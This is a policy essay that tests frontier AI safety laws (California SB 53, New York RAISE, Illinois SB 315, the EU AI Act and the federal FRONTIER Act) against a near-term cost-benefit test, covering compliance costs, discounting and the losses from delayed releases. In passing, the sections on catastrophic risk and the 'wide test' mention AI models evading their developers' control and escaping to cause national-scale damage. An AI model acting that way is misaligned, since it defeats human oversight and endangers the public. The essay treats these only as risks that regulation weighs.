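# Can frontier AI safety laws be justified by near-term costs and benefits alone?

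## The laws and the cost-benefit test

Frontier AI safety laws place safety duties on companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws since September 2025, the European Union adopted comparable rules in 2024, and members of the US Congress are working on several bills. Three kinds of duty are relevant here. An evaluation duty requires a developer to test its models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and to act on the results or publish them. An incident-reporting duty requires a developer to tell a public authority about serious safety failures within a set time. A liability rule requires a developer to pay for harm that its model causes or helps to cause.

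Some supporters of these laws argue that if advanced AI could end humanity, almost any precaution is worth its cost, because extinction would prevent so many future lives. Many readers reject this argument. Some doubt that anyone owes anything to merely possible people, and others distrust calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous stake. A case for the laws that doesn't depend on a view about future generations could persuade both groups. Budget officials could also check it with the methods they already use for rules on car brakes and drinking water.

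A duty passes the test if its benefits outweigh its costs by the standards of ordinary regulation, counting only people now alive and discounting later years at standard rates. Such a duty can be justified without giving weight to future people, though someone who does give them weight might still support a duty that fails.

### Which law imposes which duty

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, set the pattern for the other American laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including those used for later modifications. The heaviest duties apply to developers whose gross revenues, combined with those of their affiliates, exceed $500 million.

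New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on condition of amendments, has the same two thresholds. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, found the two laws nearly identical in scope. New York's law exempts academic research at universities and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Under both laws, a developer that crosses the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million must still report incidents and publish a transparency report with each new model.

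Both laws aim at "catastrophic risk", and the definition of that term determines which harms their duties can reach. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime if a person did it, with no meaningful human intervention; or evading the control of its developer or user. Harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count, and neither does a fall in a company's share price.

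The evaluation duty in California and New York is weaker than it sounds because, as Gluck points out, neither law explicitly requires any particular test. A covered developer (one large enough, with models capable enough, to fall under the law) must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk and how it uses outside evaluators. The attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework, so how much testing the developer must do depends on what it promised there.

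The incident reporting rules are more concrete. California requires a report within 15 days of discovery and New York within 72 hours, and both shorten this to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But both laws define reportable incidents narrowly. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) is reportable in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury.

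Illinois went further on evaluation with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Its main addition, according to Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026), is that an independent third party must audit a developer's safety practices every year. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how legislators included mandatory outside evaluation in drafts of both SB 53 and RAISE, then removed it before the governors signed.

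The EU AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than the American laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. Developers of such models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. The European list of harms, as CSIS notes, includes large-scale manipulation, rights violations and environmental damage, none of which the American definitions cover. The duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million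 for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), led by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, went to two House committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As of mid-September, no AI bill had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and as of 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) discussed it alongside two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will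 lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The July text of H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), remains the most detailed guide to what a federal statute might contain. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and sorts companies by revenue and by spending on AI development. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years, would need a yearly compliance audit. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization", which would report at least every six months. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count as a reportable incident, even if it harmed no one.

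| Law | Status, December 2026 | Evaluation duty | Incident-reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow own framework; no named tests | 15 days; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Nearly identical to California's | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Safety framework plus yearly independent audit | New reporting requirements for model risks |
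| EU AI Act | In force; Commission can fine since August 2026 | Evaluate models, including adversarial tests; reduce systemic risks | Serious incidents, with deadlines tiered by severity in the code of practice |
| H.R. 9925, July text | Not passed; since revised | Framework, yearly audit, continuing verification for the largest | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent |

The table has no liability column because there is little to put in it. Each state's attorney general enforces the California and New York laws by suing for a penalty, and neither law gives injured people a new claim for damages. RAISE expressly rules out private suits under the act. Victims must rely on general negligence and product-liability law. Among the federal proposals, the SAFE AI Act draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. By contrast, the July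 text of H.R. 9925 would have shielded licensed verifiers from suits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone.

### What the test compares

Since 1981, US presidents have required executive agencies to weigh costs against benefits before issuing major rules. Agencies do this in an impact analysis, following a method that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets in Circular A-4. Legislatures don't have to run this test on statutes, so applying it to SB 53 or RAISE means borrowing a method designed for federal agency rules. The test would apply more directly to a federal law such as H.R. 9925, which leaves much of the detail to rules that a Commerce Department official would write.

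A cost-benefit analysis starts with a baseline, which is what would happen without the rule. For frontier AI, the baseline keeps changing. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports on a June 2026 order that invites companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, also has pre-release testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as CSIS reports. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The auditor commitment looks much like the Illinois audit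 duty. However, the accord behind these dates is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor.

A cost-benefit test should exclude the costs and benefits of precautions that companies would take without the law. If every covered developer would hire a competent auditor anyway, requiring one adds almost no cost or benefit. But companies may drop voluntary precautions if competition tightens or a new administration loses interest. If there is a 30% chance that audits would stop without a legal duty, the duty accounts for roughly 30% of both the benefit and the cost of auditing. CSIS found that state bills mirroring industry practice became law while heavier ones failed, so analysts should expect the enacted laws to have small costs and benefits.

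The baseline should also include other laws, because a company that already reports incidents to California and Brussels gains and loses less from a third regime than from the first. The July version of H.R. 9925 would have barred states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targeted. The bill's net cost would have been the federal burden minus the state burdens it removed. None of the three bills now under consideration displaces stronger state laws, as Hashim and colleagues observe, so their costs would be added to those of the state laws.

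The laws' costs include staff time, auditors' fees, the salaries of the officials who read the reports, and whatever the public loses when a useful model is released late. Fines are a transfer from a company to a government rather than a cost to society, although the effort of avoiding them is a cost.

H.R. 9925 contains its own cost-benefit standard, which is easy to mistake for an impact analysis. Under the July text, verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard compares having the model with not having it, while an impact analysis compares having the rule with not having it, which is a harder test to satisfy. For example, a hypothetical model worth $50 billion a year to its users, with an expected catastrophic loss of $1 billion a year, would easily meet the bill's standard. But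 an analyst would still want a $10 million safeguard that halved the risk, because it would reduce expected losses by $500 million a year.

### Lives, and whose lives

Agencies convert deaths into dollars using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay, or give up in wages, to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million, and one fewer of them would be expected to die. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department's value for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has risen because prices and real incomes have grown.

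The $14.2 million figure is a price for small reductions in risk spread over many people, not an amount anyone would accept in exchange for their life. At that price, the two halves of SB 53's definition are roughly consistent, since 50 deaths come to $710 million and the threshold for property damage is $1 billion.

A cost-benefit test also requires deciding whose losses count. Under the 2003 edition of Circular A-4, agencies should focus on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. A 2023 revision allowed agencies to take a global view in some cases, usually with a supplementary estimate for Americans alone (Febrizio, Hay and Xie 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*).

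For most safety rules, it hardly matters whether an analyst counts benefits only at home or worldwide, because a guard rail in Ohio protects people in Ohio. For frontier AI, this choice may matter more than any other in the method. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so if a disaster killed people evenly across the globe, an analyst who counted only US residents would record about one death in 24. A Californian official who counted only Californians would record about one in 200. The US analyst would still count most of the costs, because most of the companies that bear them are American.

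Counting only people alive today is slightly stricter than official practice, in which analysts count everyone alive in each year the rule has effects. The difference is minor over a decade.

### Discounting

Analysts mark down future costs and benefits by a yearly percentage called the discount rate. A dollar due in t years is worth 1/(1 + r)^t dollars today, where r is the discount rate after inflation. They do this partly because people prefer to have things sooner, and partly because money a company spends on compliance today could have earned a return elsewhere.

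Those two reasons support different rates, so agencies following the 2003 text show results at both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate reflects the return savers got on long-term government debt, and the 7% rate reflects the average pre-tax return on private capital. OMB proposed 1.7% in April 2023 and settled on 2% that November. Febrizio and colleagues recount that the new edition applied to proposed rules from March 2024. OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, including the 3% and 7% rates.

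| Discount rate | $1 due in 10 years | $1 due in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82 cents | 14 cents |
| 3% | 74 cents | 5 cents |
| 7% | 51 cents | 0.1 cents |

Moving from the lowest discount rate to the highest reduces the value by about two-fifths over ten years and by more than 99% over a hundred. Anyone who bases a case for regulation on the next century must therefore justify their discount rate first. Much of the appeal of a near-term case for AI safety laws is that it mostly avoids this dispute, because it rests on the next ten years. The hundred-year figures in the right-hand column also have little bearing on a test confined to people now alive, since few of them will still be living then.

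### The formula

The pieces fit into one line:

**Net benefit = the sum over years t of (e × s × L − C) / (1 + r)^t**

L is the expected yearly loss from the harms in question. It is the sum, over all the bad events, of each event's chance of happening in a year times its cost, with each life lost valued at $14.2 million. The share of that loss within the law's reach is s. For fraud, s may be low, because a law that covers a handful of very large developers doesn't affect a fraud ring using a small free model. Effectiveness, e, is the share of the reachable loss that the law prevents, compared with the baseline. C is the law's yearly cost, also compared with the baseline, and r is the discount rate. All of these can change from year to year, and with AI they probably will.

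As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an AI-related disaster costing $100 billion. The expected loss, L, is $100 million a year. Suppose also that half of that risk comes from models the law covers (s = 0.5), and that the law prevents a fifth of that half (e = 0.2). The law then prevents a tenth of the total risk (e × s = 0.1), which lowers the yearly chance of disaster by 1 in 10,000 and is worth $10 million a year.

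The example law's benefit of $10 million a year is less than the value of one statistical life. A handful of companies could readily spend that much on compliance, so a law that achieved only this could easily fail a cost-benefit test. If the law costs $6 million a year, its net benefit is $4 million a year, which over ten years is worth about $34 million at a 3% discount rate and $28 million at 7%. If it costs $12 million a year, its costs exceed its benefits at any discount rate. When costs and benefits arrive in the same years, the discount rate changes the size of the net benefit but not its sign.

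When a law's costs come first, the discount rate can determine whether it has a net benefit or a net cost. If the same $10 million a year in benefits required $80 million up front and nothing afterwards, the law would gain about $5 million over ten years at 3% and lose about $10 million at 7%. Setting up a new federal office and a licensing scheme for verifiers, as in H.R. 9925, seems closer to this pattern than a yearly audit, whose costs recur.

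The inputs e and L are much less certain than the others. Accountants can estimate C to within a factor of a few, and OMB supplies r. But e depends on how companies would behave without the law, which nobody observes, and L can vary by many orders of magnitude depending on which harms are counted.

### The narrow test and the wide test

Two people can accept the formula, agree on the cost and the discount rate, and still reach opposite verdicts because they include different harms in L. In the narrow test, L includes only kinds of harm with a record of past losses, such as hacking, fraud and industrial accidents. In the wide test, L covers every expected harm to people now alive, including predicted disasters that have no precedent, such as an engineered pandemic that a model helped to create or a model that escapes its developer's control and does damage on a national scale.

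Counting only near-term costs and benefits has advantages. Insurers and police forces keep figures on past losses, which a sceptic can check. Forecasts of unprecedented disasters come largely from people who already worry about them, and an official who counts one speculative catastrophe will struggle to exclude others. An analyst who counts disasters that have never happened should also count cures that a delayed model might have found.

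However, leaving a harm out of the sum amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which is usually a worse forecast than a rough guess. In other fields, governments regulate before a first disaster. US authorities, for example, had been licensing civilian nuclear reactors for two decades before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The wide test is right in principle, because an expected loss should include every possible outcome, weighted by its probability. The narrow test is still worth running, because a duty that passes it meets even the harshest critics' objections.

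The American laws fit the narrow test badly. Their definition of catastrophic risk centers on single incidents that cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A thousand frauds of $1 million each would add up to the same damage but fall outside that definition. In a narrow test, L may therefore be large while s stays small, and much of the benefit has to come as a by-product. For example, security measures that protect a model's weights from a hostile state can also keep out ordinary criminals. The laws fit a wide test far better, because the disasters that dominate L are the ones legislators had in mind.

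The scale of the possible losses also changes. At $14.2 million a life, a pandemic that killed a million Americans would be a loss of $14.2 trillion before counting any economic damage. Cutting the yearly chance of such a pandemic by just 1 in 100,000 would be worth $142 million a year, fourteen times the benefit in the earlier example. No one can measure a change in risk that small, though regulators have ways of dealing with benefits they cannot quantify. Still, because such a small reduction would be worth so much, people who run the wide test tend to find the laws cheap. Neither test gives any weight to people not yet born, so even the wide test counts human extinction only as the deaths of the roughly eight billion people alive today.

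## What compliance costs

Governments have seldom estimated what a frontier AI law would cost the companies it covers. The closest official figure comes from a federal rule that never took effect. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, proposed requiring quarterly reports from anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or owned a very large computing cluster. The bureau estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that this would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. It thought that "between zero and 15 companies" met the thresholds. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or two months of one person's time.

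The proposal had the same computing threshold as the California and New York laws and overlapped with them in content. Companies would have described their current and planned training runs, their protections against theft of a model's weights, and the results of their adversarial tests (red-teaming). They would have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions and seven more for any follow-up. The proposal did not require any tests, so the 5,000 hours cover writing up results but not running the tests. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule.

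The bureau didn't convert its hours into dollars. California's 2024 assessment of its privacy rules valued a lawyer's time at $100.61 an hour (Rinehart 2025, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*). At that wage, 5,000 hours would cost about $503,000, or $33,500 for each of 15 companies. Outside lawyers and senior machine-learning engineers cost much more, but even at $400 an hour the total would be only $2 million a year.

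Industry groups replied that the estimated hours were far too low. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, wrote that the figure "vastly underestimates" the work, and SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), from a software trade association, made the same complaint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) drew on a survey of members and listed the people each report would involve: computing infrastructure staff, model developers, testers, staff who forecast customer demand, and the lawyers who support them all.

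Split among five teams and four reports, 333 hours gives each team about two working days per report, which does look low given that list. But none of the three groups offered its own figure, and all three were asking for less frequent reports, which gave them a reason to stress the burden. The only dollar figure in the debate came from Peko Wan, who runs a company that helps shops take cryptocurrency payments. According to Rinehart, she told a trade publication that each company might pay $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At the top of her range, 15 companies would pay $12.2 million a year, about 24 times the cost of the official hours at the lawyer's wage.

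Official estimates of paperwork burdens have a poor record, with errors in both directions. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 200 such estimates. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. It is therefore quite possible that the true burden is ten times the Commerce figure, which would raise the cost to $5 million a year at the lawyer's wage.

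### Billion-dollar estimates for other laws

The multibillion-dollar cost figures that critics of AI regulation often cite are mostly for laws on how ordinary businesses use data and software. A major source is the assessment mentioned above. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of California's proposed rules on privacy, cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions. Those rules would have covered up to 52,326 businesses, about 3,500 times as many as the Commerce proposal.

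The team estimated that the whole package would cost $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of $1.0 billion a year over ten years. Cybersecurity audits accounted for $2.0 billion of the first-year cost, and the rule on automated decisions for $835 million. For that rule, the team assumed that each business would need a software developer for four to six hours a day over 60 working days at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810 per business. It then averaged three scenarios, in which a quarter, half or all of the businesses had to comply. A lender that screens applicants with software would bear this cost, but a company would not bear it just for training a frontier model.

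California's May 2025 revision of the package dropped the regulation of AI and cut the projected first-year cost by 64% (National Law Review, 2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that the ten-year cost fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* for the final rules puts the continuing cost for a typical business at $20,431 a year. Fifteen companies paying that much would spend about $300,000 a year in total, and the cost of the rules reaches billions because so many businesses must comply.

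The same statement estimates benefits of $282 billion over ten years from reduced cybercrime. That figure deserves at least as much suspicion as the cost estimates, because it includes $111 billion in 2037 alone, about fifty times the $2.2 billion in losses that Californians reported to the FBI in 2023.

Rinehart used the 2024 inputs to calculate ten-year costs, discounted at 2%, of $4–7 billion for risk assessments and $18–28 billion for automated decisions. Both ranges are about ten times what the inputs give, which looks like an arithmetic error. The automated-decision rule costs $835 million in the first year and $125–250 million in each later year, for a discounted ten-year total of $1.9–2.9 billion. The same calculation gives $0.5–0.7 billion for risk assessments. Rinehart's figure for automated decisions alone also exceeds the official ten-year cost of the whole package.

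Rinehart's criticism of the official method is better. He objects to averaging the three scenarios because the cost estimate for a rule meant for every business should assume that every business complies. His preferred estimate for automated decisions makes that assumption and comes to $31–49 billion, or about $3–5 billion with the tenfold error removed. That is still a large sum, but a legislator can learn almost nothing from it about the cost of regulating 15 AI developers.

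### Estimates by language model

Rinehart also asked three AI models to play the part of a compliance officer and estimate the hours each rule would take. For the first year of the Commerce rule, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140, against the official 333. The first-year estimates don't support his conclusion that the models consistently predicted higher costs than the official sources. ChatGPT's estimate for the Commerce rule was below the official figure, and its range for California's automated-decision rule, 80 to 300 hours, was also lower than the official 240 to 360.

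The three models' estimates were closer together for later years, and all three were higher than the state's estimate of the work California's rules would take. The state had assumed that yearly costs would fall to between 15% and 30% of the first year's. That is probably too low for frontier developers, because they release new models often and must publish a transparency report with each one.

These answers are weak evidence. Rinehart did not run the obvious test of comparing them with the hours companies logged under an earlier rule. The official estimates may also have been in the models' training data, in which case the models' agreement with them means little. The answers for one short rule also differed by a factor of four, which is another reason to doubt them.

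The method worked less well on AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions. In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart (2025) reports ten-year costs per company of between $620,000 and $8.3 million. The upper figure is hard to reconcile with a first-year cost of at most $132,000, even allowing for audits that start in 2030. His totals for the economy are in the trillions of dollars, though he warns that they "are sure to be higher than actual impact".

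One of these exercises did concern a frontier law, New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025 Rinehart used the models to estimate the hours each company would need to comply, and his later article reports 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 a year after that. At $100.61 an hour, this is $108,000 to $283,000 in the first year and $28,000 to $161,000 a year afterward. The estimates predate the governor's amendments, which brought the bill close to California's law, so they apply only roughly to the current version. They are also guesses about paperwork and compliance staff, and probably leave out most of the cost of testing a model.

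### Public spending, testing and audits

*SB 53* (2025), a fiscal analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations, reports that the state's Department of Justice expected the bill to cost it about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year afterwards. The money would pay for consultants and eight staff, who would set up a reporting system, read incident reports, investigate and bring cases. The state also expected to spend $2.5 million on planning a public computing cluster, which is unrelated to the bill's safety duties.

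The analysis concerns a July 2025 draft that still required audits from 2030, and it leaves out developers' own costs. Even so, it suggests that the Commerce figure is low. California expected its officials to spend $2 million a year receiving reports and enforcing the law, four times what companies would spend writing their reports, based on the Commerce estimate of hours. Part of the gap is enforcement, which the Commerce estimate did not include.

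European figures are of little help. The European Commission published its impact assessment for the AI Act in 2021, before legislators added the duties on general-purpose models. Its cost estimates therefore cover high-risk uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants.

Testing and outside audits probably cost much more than the paperwork. Developers and evaluators usually agree on prices in private, so any estimate has to start from the cost of computing and staff. One price for computing comes from *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a different duty, requiring AI companies to release small copies of their largest models for outside researchers to study. They estimate that one copy would cost $92,759, based on a cloud price of $12.29 an hour for each specialised chip. At that price, a year of safety tests that used 100,000 chip-hours would cost $1.2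 million.

Staff would cost more than computing. A team of 20 specialists at $500,000 each, including overheads, would cost $10 million a year. With computing, one developer's testing programme would cost about $11 million, and 15 such programmes about $170 million. The size of the team and the amount of computing are guesses, and a large developer may well spend several times as much. A cost-benefit test, however, depends on how much of this spending a law would cause.

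### What developers would do anyway

Behnke and colleagues show how to exclude costs that businesses would bear without a new rule. California's rules would have required businesses to give people at least two ways to opt out of automated decisions. Businesses already had to offer ways to opt out of data sales, so the team counted only the programming needed to extend them. Excluding existing costs in a similar way removes much of the cost of a frontier AI law.

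In October 2024, before any American state had passed a frontier AI safety law, SIIA was advising the Commerce Department on how to ask about companies' frontier safety frameworks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said evaluation and red-teaming staff would have to contribute to companies' reports to the department. At least some developers were therefore writing frameworks and testing models by choice. A law that makes a company publish its framework and follow it adds legal review, record-keeping, and any testing the company would otherwise have skipped.

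Outside scrutiny has since become part of the baseline too. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a nonbinding accord with six signatories under which AI companies agreed to hire auditors (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but says it leaves other governance questions unanswered.

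Two of the signatories have gone further. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have much the same access as Anthropic's own employees. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). For these two companies, a legal duty to hire an auditor might change little except the auditor's terms of reference.

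Subtracting all of this would be a mistake. Only six companies signed the accord, and an audit requirement would be an entirely new expense for a covered developer that has no auditor. Companies also sometimes adopt a precaution because they expect a law or hope to prevent one. An analyst should count that spending, since the prospect of regulation caused it.

### Overlapping laws and smaller companies

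Developers complain that they must answer to several governments at once. SIIA asked the Commerce Department to align its reports with the European code of practice, so that companies working in several jurisdictions would not have to do the same work twice. The complaint is stronger now that California, New York, Illinois and the EU all have rules for frontier models.

Complying with several similar laws costs less than the number of laws suggests, because most of the work is reusable. A company that has written a framework for California can use nearly the same document in New York. If complying with each additional law cost a quarter as much as complying with the first, four laws would cost 1.75 times as much as one. Different deadlines are also manageable, because a company can prepare every incident report within New York's 72 hours and send the same facts to California. It would lose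 the extra time California allows for investigation, so its first reports would contain more mistakes. Audits could be more expensive to duplicate. If Illinois and a future federal regulator each required their own approved auditor, developers would pay twice for much the same inspection.

Another objection is that the thresholds will catch smaller organisations as computing gets cheaper. Omaar (2024) argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that computing thresholds could burden open-source projects while missing some high-performing models. SIIA had the same worry about start-ups. The Commerce Department had already responded in its Federal Register notice that it expected the number of covered companies to rise, but that all those then above the thresholds were "well-resourced technology companies" and it planned to update the thresholds as the technology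 advanced. This reassurance depends on future officials making the updates.

The $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws is a second safeguard, since it leaves start-ups and open-source groups with only the cheaper tasks, which are incident reports and transparency reports. Inflation will slowly lower the threshold in real terms. After ten years at 3% a year, $500 million would be worth about $370 million in today's money, which is still far more than a small start-up's revenue.

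### A yearly cost for each duty

The table is the author's synthesis of these figures and shows the added yearly cost of each duty for 15 companies together, after the first year's setup. An hour of staff time costs $100 in the low case, close to the lawyer's wage in California's assessment. The middle case uses $250, the top of a range that one of Rinehart's AI models produced for senior legal and technical staff. The high case uses $400, about what he found contract software engineers charging. A full-time specialist therefore costs $200,000, $500,000 or $800,000 a year in the three cases.

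| Duty | Low | Middle | High | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $2.5 million | $6 million | $18 million | 333 hours per company (low), 1,140 hours (middle) or Wan's $815,500 (high), plus $2 million for one state's officials, or $6 million for three in the high case |
| Evaluation: framework, transparency reports and tests | $0.4 million | $23 million | $146 million | 280, 1,600 or 2,810 hours of paperwork per company, plus 0%, 10% or 50% of a testing programme with 20 staff |
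| Yearly outside audit | $4 million | $27 million | $144 million | Six auditors per company and as much staff time again to assist them; the law causes 10%, 30% or 100% of the cost |
| Liability rule, legal work only | $0 | $8 million | $48 million | No extra staff, one lawyer or four lawyers per company |

The estimate for incident reporting has the best evidence, though the Commerce hours were for scheduled reports and incidents can happen at any time. Even a company with no incidents needs someone on call who can meet a 24-hour deadline. The liability row is the most speculative. Companies already employ lawyers to handle negligence claims, and the row leaves out damages and insurance premiums.

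Together the four duties cost about $7 million a year in the low case, $64 million in the middle case and $356 million in the high case. Most of the difference between the middle and high cases comes from testing and auditing, because the high case assumes that companies would do far less of both without a law. In the middle case, each company would pay about $4 million a year, less than 1% of revenue even for one that earns only $500 million. In the high case, $6 million of the total goes on state officials, and each company would pay about $23 million. That is a tiny share of Google's revenue, but nearly 5% of revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold.

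## What delay and lost innovation cost

The middle estimate for compliance, $64 million a year for all four duties, leaves out what the public loses when a useful model arrives late or never. That loss can be far larger, and it is easy to overlook because users aren't billed for it. In *The Hidden Impact of Government Delays*, Mitchell complains that losses from delay are easy to overlook in regulation generally.

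### Which duties cause delay

Disclosure duties cause little delay because a developer doesn't need anyone's permission to release a model. Staff can write the transparency reports that California and New York require during testing. Developers file incident reports after an incident, and the Illinois audit happens yearly regardless of what the developer releases. A developer that would have skipped a safety test may need extra days to run it, but neither California nor New York sets a minimum testing time.

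Pre-release approval can cause much more delay. Under a licensing scheme like the one in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, every covered model waits for an official decision. A power to block releases, as in the SAFE AI Act draft, causes less delay if officials seldom use it, because most models still come out on schedule. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes giving government the power to stop or discourage the release of models with a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe.

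The investor David Sacks has mocked this kind of approval as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. They do, but an industry can thrive while its customers wait years for better products. Aircraft makers, for example, do well even though certifying a new airliner takes years.

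A law can also stop a model from being built. Compliance costs of less than 1% of revenue are unlikely to do that, but the risk of being refused a licence after spending billions on training could. Users would then go without the model's improvements until a rival supplied something equivalent.

### Pricing a late release

The cost to users of a late release is:

**Days of delay × daily gain per user from the new model over the old one × number of users**

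The best evidence on what users gain comes from *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked American adults who use AI chatbots whether they would give up all such tools for a month for a sum that varied at random between $1 and $500. From the share who refused each sum, they estimated how much compensation users would need. The average was $98 a month in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Across about 115 million users, the later figure implies a consumer surplus (the value to users beyond what they pay) of $172 billion a year. Nguyen updates the estimates on a web page, also called *What is generative AI worth?*, and puts the annual surplus at $183 billion in July 2026.

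The median user would have accepted just $11.48 a month in March 2026, so a minority of heavy users account for most of the total. A cost-benefit test should still use the average, because the test adds up everyone's losses.

Delaying a release costs users less than the full $172 billion a year, or $472 million a day. That figure is the loss from having no AI tools at all, and users waiting for a new model still have the old one. The surveys didn't measure what people would pay for the newest model over its predecessor, so the gain here is a rough estimate. The average value per user rose by $26.50 a month over the eight months between the surveys. If better models caused the whole rise, three months of progress were worth about $10 a month to each user, or 33 cents a day. The table uses that figure as the gain from one new generation of models.

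| What users go without | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| All AI tools (not what a delay causes) | $14.2 billion | $42.5 billion |
| One new generation, from every developer | $1.1 billion | $3.4 billion |
| One new generation, from a developer that 19% of users rely on | $210 million | $630 million |

The last row uses Claude's share of users in the March survey. Its estimate of the loss is probably too high for a single company, because the average respondent used 2.6 tools and could turn to another. For the whole industry, users would lose $38 million a day, so two days of delay would cost them more than the middle estimate for a year of compliance. If a licensing law delayed every release by 30 days and four generations came out each year, users would lose about $4.5 billion a year, 70 times the middle estimate for compliance.

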